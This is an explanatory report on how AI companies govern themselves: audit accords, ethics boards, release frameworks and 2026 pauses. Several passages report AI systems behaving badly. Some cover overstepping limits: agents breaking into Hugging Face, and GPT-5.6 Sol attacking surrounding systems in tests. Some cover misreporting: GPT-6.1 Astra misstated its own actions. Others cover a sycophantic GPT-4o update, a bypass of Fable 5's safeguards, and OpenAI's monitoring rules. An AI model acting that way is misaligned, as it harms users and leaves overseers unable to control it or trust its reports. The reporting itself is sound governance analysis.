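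The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO staff and peers from other companies | The company itself | An outside auditor |
| Who chooses the checker | INPO | The company | The company |
| Who pays | All members, through dues | The company | The company |
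| Who sees the results | The company, its insurer and, for the scores, other chief executives | The trade association | A committee of the company's board |
| What can follow a bad result | Embarrassment, dearer insurance and pressure on the board, with the NRC able to close the plant | Very little | The company has promised to fix the problem |

The accord is stronger on paper than the early Responsible Care programme because it requires an outside audit. Its main weakness is that each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a company that expects a harsh report can hire someone else. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, even though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter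 rules on who may do them.

Even an honest auditor may struggle to win general trust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The people who know most about testing models for danger often come from that movement or the labs. INPO's inspectors also came from the industry they inspected, but nobody expected them to be neutral about whether nuclear plants should exist.

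### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons. Critics of the comparison object that AI is used throughout the economy, changes quickly, and presents risks that experts disagree about. Hatz replies that comparing the two fields can be useful even when they differ, because we can learn from finding out why a policy would not transfer.

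AI companies do share some of the fear that kept INPO's members working together. The accord's promise that models will not hack into other systems followed incidents at three companies, but all six signed it. A much worse incident at one lab could bring strict rules for the rest.

Competition makes peer inspection harder for AI companies than for nuclear operators. When Three Mile Island shut down, its customers could not switch to a better-run reactor. An AI company's customers can change models in an afternoon, so a rival's accident may be good for business. A lab is also unlikely to let a competitor's engineers spend two weeks reading its training methods, though power companies allow roughly that kind of access to their plants. AI companies therefore need professional auditors rather than the peer inspectors INPO could use.

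The biggest difference is that no regulator like the NRC backs the accord. If an auditor reports that a lab's controls don't work, the company's own board committee decides what to do, and no federal agency has the power to close the lab. The Peach Bottom case suggests that a company can ignore private criticism for years under those conditions. Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require AI companies to have explicit AI risk coverage when they bid for public contracts, which would give insurers a reason to read the audits.

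The easiest part of INPO to copy is probably its funding by members. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use the money to assign an auditor to each company. The auditors would still depend on the industry for their income, as INPO does, but no single company could fire its auditor for writing a critical report.

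## Ethics boards and responsible-AI teams in technology companies

Technology companies set up ethics boards and teams years before six of them agreed to hire outside auditors. An outside board is usually made up of academics, activists and other experts who meet a few times a year. A responsible-AI team consists of employees who try to find and reduce harms from the company's AI products. Both mostly give advice that managers can reject.

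### Google's advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the AI principles it had published the year before. The council was to meet four times that year and discuss subjects such as face recognition. One of its members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met.

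The council reviewed nothing, so its collapse isn't evidence about whether outside advice changes products. It does show how hard choosing advisers is. Google wanted a range of political views, which is reasonable for a company with billions of users, but many employees thought James's appointment gave respectability to views that harmed their colleagues. Google had picked all the members itself, so nobody else had a stake in defending the choice.

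### What Axon's board changed

Axon makes Tasers and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. Its AI ethics board began in 2018 and lasted four years. At the start, most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, and critics published an open letter about the board's composition and rules.

*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board worked. The board advised Axon but did not approve products. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings. Members had to keep products in development confidential but could discuss them publicly after release. They sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers. Rick Smith, the chief executive, regularly came to meetings.

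The board concluded in 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and asked Axon not to develop face-matching products. Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. (The Policing Project, at New York University, provided the board's staff.) In public, Smith promised only that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex.

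In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to promote laws controlling licence-plate readers. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* reports that Axon changed how it deployed its own plate readers after the board warned that police could misuse them to track people.

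These changes affected products, not just what people said, though the members were describing their own influence. Axon might have held back on face recognition anyway because the technology worked badly on body cameras. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft also stopped or restricted sales of face recognition to American police in 2020, after the protests over the murder of George Floyd. But Axon decided a year earlier, when, by Smith's account, police agencies wanted the product, so the board probably at least affected the timing.

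### The armed drones

Axon also asked the board to consider Project Ion, a plan for drones carrying Tasers. Police would use them only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board spent more than a year on the plan, and the police officers among its members described shootings that such a drone might have prevented. Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, told The Record the members understood the case for the drone. But some doubted that all of the country's 18,000 police agencies would use it properly, however well Axon designed it. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot.

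A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, where surveillance cameras would help the drones find an attacker. The board had never considered this use, and had warned Axon for years against constant surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without first consulting the board, as the board's operating principles required.

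Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. One of them, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the pilot, so the resignations were about more than the drone. In their statement, the members acknowledged that Axon had rejected their advice before, but said that this time it had broken its commitment to consult them. The same day, Smith said Axon was pausing the project, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

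Axon had gone ahead after the vote and paused after the resignations, which suggests that the board's strongest power was to resign publicly. It could use that power only once. By January 2023 Smith was again discussing drones in schools, and that July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground vehicles. In September the company told The Markup that it was still exploring an armed drone in its research programme but had nothing for sale. It has since expanded its wider police drone business. Roebuck (2026), in *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, reports a $1.2 billion deal covering the US and Canada.

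Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. An Axon executive leads the council. The Markup found no public reports from the council, and found that Axon seemed to have removed the old board's reports from its website.

Axon returned to face recognition in December 2025, when it began testing it on the body cameras of about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, with watch lists of about 7,000 people. Staff would analyse the results later, so the officers would not learn of matches during the trial. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that the technology had become much more accurate, that Axon had kept researching it in the laboratory throughout, and that the new council had contributed its views. In an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel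 Colorado, Friedman objected that Axon had not published its accuracy tests, so outsiders could not judge whether the original problem was solved.

A company should be able to change its mind when a technology improves. But the old board would have seen the test results and been free to discuss them after release. Now the public must rely mostly on Axon's account of them.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

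Employees usually know more about a company's products than an outside board does, but they depend on the company for their jobs. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI group, wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and several others on the risks of very large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that the models used a lot of energy, that the training text was too large for anyone to check properly, and that the models could repeat the prejudices in it. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

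In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of the Google authors. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and what exactly they had said. She wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women, criticising Google's diversity efforts. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

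Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had shared the paper for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru replied that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information, never for how well they covered earlier research.

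Dean may have been right about the gaps in the paper, but authors can usually fix missing references, and a conference has its own reviewers to look for them. The conference accepted the paper and published it in March 2021. The month before, Google had fired Mitchell as well, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers working on another paper to "strike a positive tone". Gebru's paper probably would not have slowed Google's work on language models even if her managers had welcomed it, because her group had no authority over that work. But the dispute made it riskier for other researchers to write something similar.

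### Microsoft's ethics team and its review of sensitive uses

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. It had about 30 members in 2020, when a reorganisation cut it to about seven. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, an executive said at the time that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the rest of the team, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

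One of the team's last projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that the tool could imitate living artists and hurt their income, and suggested blocking the artists' names in prompts. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns. Both statements could be true if Microsoft chose a weaker fix.

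Microsoft kept its central Office of Responsible AI, which reviews "sensitive uses" of AI. Employees must report a project to the office if it could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Reviewers tell the product team what to change, and they take difficult or novel cases to a wider group of experts and executives. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report gives a total of more than 900 cases since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023.

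The total shows that employees use the process but not how often it changes anything, so the examples are more informative. Custom Neural Voice can produce a synthetic voice that sounds almost exactly like a real person. After the review, Microsoft limited who could buy it and for what purposes, and added checks that the speaker had agreed. In 2022 the company also announced that it would remove face analysis features that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age, explaining that experts disagreed about what emotions are and whether faces reliably reveal them. Existing customers had a year to stop using these features.

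Microsoft has also refused sales. Its president, Brad Smith, said in 2019 that the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Smith thought the system would wrongly flag too many women and people of colour. That refusal came before the current process started, so we can't credit it to the sensitive-use reviewers.

All of these examples come from Microsoft, which decided what to publish. Still, restricting a voice product or withdrawing a feature costs sales, and outsiders can check whether the company did it. The central office probably lasted longer than the Ethics and Society team because employees have to report certain projects to it, whereas a product manager could stop inviting the ethics team to meetings.

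### How ethics staff gain influence

The earliest detailed account of these jobs is *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd. They interviewed "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, their term for staff responsible for handling ethical problems across a company. They found that ethics owners had to work within three common beliefs: that talented engineers can solve ethical problems without much outside help, that such problems have technical solutions, and that ethics must not hurt the company too much in the market. An ethics owner who challenges these beliefs may find that colleagues stop listening, but one who accepts them may end up with a checklist that engineers like because it requires little of them.

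*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, a 2023 study by Sanna Ali and colleagues, found that responsible-AI staff had to rely heavily on persuading product managers one at a time. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they had built. They often became involved just before a launch, when the product team had little time for changes. Companies also judged product teams by numbers such as how many people used a feature, while the benefit of preventing a harm was hard to measure.

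Ethics staff responded by presenting their proposals as improvements to the product. At the insulin pump company, the reviewer might stop talking about her duty to sleeping patients and tell the head of product that two stalls in 400 pumps would mean thousands of complaints. This argument could get the button added, but it would not work for a harm that customers never notice or that falls on someone else. Ali and colleagues also found that people who raised ethical problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

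### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to August 2025 that collected evidence from people working on AI in industry. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found nothing new.

The review found that companies have become more systematic. In the early studies, developers often discovered bias by accident or after a public complaint. Since 2023 many have described regular fairness tests and specialist jobs, and a few companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Much of this evidence comes from comparing different people in different years, but one study interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They thought companies in general had begun to treat AI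 ethics as more important.

The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 found that even the people assigned to it often lacked the training they needed. For example, some developers tried to make a model fair to women by deleting each person's sex from the data, although other details, such as job title, can still reveal it. More than 100 papers found that the available guidelines and tools were too abstract for everyday decisions.

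These counts show how often researchers heard a complaint, not what share of companies have the problem. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the papers and only two papers reported controlled experiments, so the research explains well why ethics staff feel frustrated but offers little evidence of how much they change products. Most of it also concerns older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues say that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic still need studying. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well but also have some interest in how it is perceived.

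### The product managers' view

Ethics staff and engineers tend to see product managers as the people who decide whether to act on a concern. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* asked product managers about their role in 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people. They mostly saw themselves as carrying out standards that senior managers had set. Some assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethics. One said that promotions depended on shipping products. If engineers defer to product managers and product managers defer to executives, a concern can pass through the company without anyone deciding what to do about it.

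In the survey, about 80% of respondents had taken at least one step to use generative AI responsibly, most often protecting private data. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Respondents who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI had 1.9 to 4.4 times the odds of taking each of the eight steps, after the researchers adjusted for company size and industry. Respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing.

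The study's summary describes this as making some practices up to fourteen times more likely, but the 14.4 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Suppose 5% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of about 0.76 for people at companies with a policy, which is a probability of 43%. They would be about nine times as likely to do the testing, which is still a large difference. The estimate is also imprecise because only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing.

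None of this proves that a policy or a committed leader causes better practice. A company that fears a lawsuit might write a policy and hire testers at the same time, or the testers might have written the policy. The survey relied on people's own descriptions of their work, and someone who works on responsible AI is more likely to know that a policy exists. About half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Google funded the research. A stronger study would introduce a policy or a new incentive in some randomly chosen teams first, then compare what they shipped with what the other teams did.

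### Ethics washing

Critics accuse companies of ethics washing, or using boards, principles and teams mainly for publicity. The interviews offer some support for this. Deng and colleagues cite several studies in which staff worried that their fairness tests and documentation had become box-ticking, or in which companies adopted ethical practices only when it suited their business. Google publicly announced its council, but the council gave no advice.

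But some of this work has affected products, so the strongest version of the charge is wrong. Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for six years, and Microsoft took emotion recognition away from customers who were using it. Good publicity may have been one of the reasons, but the changes were still real. A company that wanted only publicity could have got it more easily by publishing another set of principles.

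Companies' commitments to ethical oversight last only as long as managers want them to. Microsoft cut its ethics team when its leaders were in a hurry to release new models, and Axon bypassed its board when its chief executive, Rick Smith, wanted to respond to a school shooting. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop". Research gives his view some support, since ethics staff often secure money and time by pointing to regulations, including ones that have not yet taken effect.

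Legal requirements can also turn into box-ticking. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a workshop at an AI start-up of about ten people, where developers reviewed 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. They prioritized the ones that helped users or made their own work easier, and saw the ones meant for outside checking as paperwork. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, so his colleagues may have held back some criticism. Records that seem useless to a developer may still be the only way for outsiders to tell whether a review changed the product.

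## Who decides whether an AI model is released

Ethics teams usually had to persuade product managers one at a time. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have since written their own safety frameworks for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. These frameworks list the capabilities that call for extra safeguards and identify, with varying clarity, who makes the decision. The labs can change these frameworks.

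### From the tests to the decision

OpenAI has published its procedure and a fairly detailed account of how it applied it to GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a release decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff test what the model can do in areas where it could cause severe harm, such as hacking and biological weapons, and write a report on the results.
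2. They compare the results with two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
3. Staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, reviews both reports and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection.
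4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information about the decision, and can reverse it.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. A model gets this rating for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had disclosed. When experts had it attack a hardened browser, it escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

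Judging the safeguards was much less exact. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The framework's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't specify a sufficient refusal rate. Someone has to decide whether 91.5% is enough, so the choice of who decides matters a great deal.

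At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he chooses decides whether a model is released. The Safety Advisory Group only gives advice, and OpenAI's leaders can also decide without involving it. The board committee has formal power over releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in 2025 that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had dealt with a problem, but he would not say whether it had ever done so.

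### Four labs compared

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of 12 companies. Four of the largest labs divide the decision like this:

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override the decision | Does the lab disclose overrides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board's Safety and Security Committee | It publishes factors behind major releases, but does not promise to publish a rejected recommendation |
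| Anthropic | Staff who write reports on capabilities and safeguards, with some outside feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, though the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports | It publishes summaries of the reports, but does not promise to publish internal dissent |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A governance body that the framework does not identify | Nobody named | No promise |
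| Meta | Reviewers from research, product and other teams | A leadership team | Nobody named | No promise |

These are the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since revised theirs. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives. It also recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group.

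Anthropic came closest to binding review, because both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve release decisions. But in 2024 it gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan was judging research he helped to lead, whereas NASA's technical authorities have budgets and reporting lines outside the projects they check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, since its members have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. Under the 2025 policy, however, the trust received the reports but did not vote on releases.

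### How the frameworks score

Stelling and her colleagues did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A statement that a company "may" do something scored lower than a commitment to do it.

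The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without devising new provisions.

The scores for independent checks varied widely:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Best of the 12 |
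|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 90% (G42) |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |

The median score for an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for internal audit. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they make release decisions. So the frameworks usually describe the decision, but few give anyone much independence to challenge it. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit, but its policy limited auditors to checking whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had made its models safer. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

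SaferAI scored companies on their documents, so a careful company with a vague framework could do worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a report on its safety tests, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The scores also depended on the researchers' judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so other people can at least dispute them in detail.

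### Fines for breaking a framework

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, has required large AI developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to publish a framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. A public lawsuit would probably worry a lab more than the fine.

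Violations are also hard to define. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had treated as High for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

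OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that serves as its legal framework under SB 53. It uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models OpenAI has released to customers, and covers internal use only in some cases. The rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development is in the Preparedness Framework, so it is doubtful whether California could fine OpenAI for ignoring it. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025.

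This is a sensible way for a company to limit its legal risk, but it weakens the law. SB 53 lets companies decide most of what they promise and fines them for breaking those promises, which gives them a reason to promise less.

### OpenAI's safety teams

A framework also depends on the people who run the tests, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety staff. In 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* reports. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups.

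In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time and said he wanted to work more independently. In February 2026 the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and called this a routine reorganisation.

Unlike those teams, OpenAI's preparedness team ran the tests that feed into a release decision, which is why a report about it in August 2026 attracted so much attention. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The reason given was streamlining before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team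 and said it had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, senior staff handle separate subjects, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. The arrangement could work well if Jain or the Safety Advisory Group puts the results together. If nobody does, OpenAI could repeat the problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator received information about the flight-control software in fragments.

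A change in OpenAI's leadership may matter more. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. That executive has to weigh a model's progress against the case for delaying it, much as Lawrence Mulloy did when he was responsible for both the shuttle's booster schedule and its safety requirements.

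### Anthropic's pause commitment

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made an unusually strong promise to stop training more capable models if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's safeguards, and not to resume until it had better ones. Later versions added an exception under which Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor developed equally dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

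In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic said it would instead publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

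Michael Davis's argument for engineering codes has the same weakness that Anthropic complained about. An engineer who refuses dangerous work achieves little if her employer can easily find someone else to do it. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. A commitment that lapses when competitors move fast gives the least protection when the company is most tempted to take risks.

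The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify.

### Releases over objections

The best-documented cases of companies releasing AI over reviewers' objections involve unreliable or unpleasant chatbots, and none involves a model that had crossed a threshold for catastrophic harm.

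In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body that was supposed to approve such uses. When The New York Times asked in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had gone ahead without the board's approval, then confirmed that it had.

In March 2023 two Google employees who reviewed AI products recommended against releasing Bard, the company's first public chatbot. According to The New York Times, their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks before senior executives saw it. Gennai said that the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to go ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes and added some risks they had missed. Google released Bard as an experiment later that month. If the newspaper's account is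 right, the executives never saw the recommendation, so they did not override it.

OpenAI documented the third case itself. Before it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Automated tests and a trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. The new version flattered people and encouraged some of their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company admitted that the release was a mistake and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. Like Roger Boisjoly in the *Challenger* teleconference, the testers were at a disadvantage because they could not support their concern with numbers.

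We know about the first two cases because journalists found out, and about the third because the product failed in public. A lab that overrode its safety staff and then had no trouble would have little reason to tell anyone.

### Models that labs held back in 2026

In April, Anthropic decided not to offer its Claude Mythos Preview model to the general public. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction, so the company's leaders chose it themselves. The company gave up sales to everyone else for about two months, until it released Claude Fable 5,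 a related model with more safeguards, in June.

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest tests that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The Hugging Face break-in had already made OpenAI more cautious, although Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI presented these as company decisions and did not name who made them, though Altman defended them publicly.

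The company also introduced a useful rule that gives staff 30 minutes to show that a highest-priority alert about a model from its monitoring system is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, where NASA's managers should have left it in 1986. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models being monitored.

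OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the concern. It had added safeguards in the meantime. In 56% of runs of one test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model may behave better in a test than in real use. At first OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. It had a safety reason to keep others out, but also a commercial reason to give selected customers early access, because it sees sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026).

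**GPT-6.1 Astra, September.** OpenAI had expected to release this model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain's explanation that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. OpenAI lost some of the work that went into the model, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

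On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. Smaller research projects continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

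### The order to take down Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped a release that a lab wanted to continue. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Amazon warned officials about a way to bypass the model's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, and imposed export controls so strict that the company took both models offline entirely.

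Anthropic could not reject this order as it could a recommendation from a safety group. But officials had no published test for when a model was too dangerous and no established procedure for deciding. Amazon took its concern to the Treasury secretary, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops its own AI models, so its warning needed an independent check. Anthropic had ninety minutes, which left very little time to offer such a check or fix the flaw.

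The weakness may have been serious enough to justify acting that quickly. Outsiders can't tell, because the government did not explain what evidence would lead it to intervene. The order did not end the product line, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable to the public.

Amodei had argued earlier in June that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside tests showed unacceptable risks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wants a technically capable agency to assess each company's most powerful models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a release is planned. Because companies want to launch quickly, a check just before release is likely to be rushed. It would also miss accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

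### Why the labs held back

There is no public evidence that reviewers at any lab in 2026 stopped leaders who were determined to release a model. The best candidate for such a case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety tests found a specific problem, the head of safety explained it, and a launch that was only weeks away did not happen. The tests probably changed the decision, but OpenAI's leaders had the power to release the model anyway, and we don't know how much they wanted to.

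The August pause was partly due to a written rule. In 2023, when no model could hack this well, OpenAI decided that it would need safeguards while developing a Critical model. That made it harder to argue in 2026 that the company could wait until release to add them. The two Anthropic decisions look more like the leaders' own choice, since Anthropic's policy did not require the first and Amodei said no incident had led to the second.

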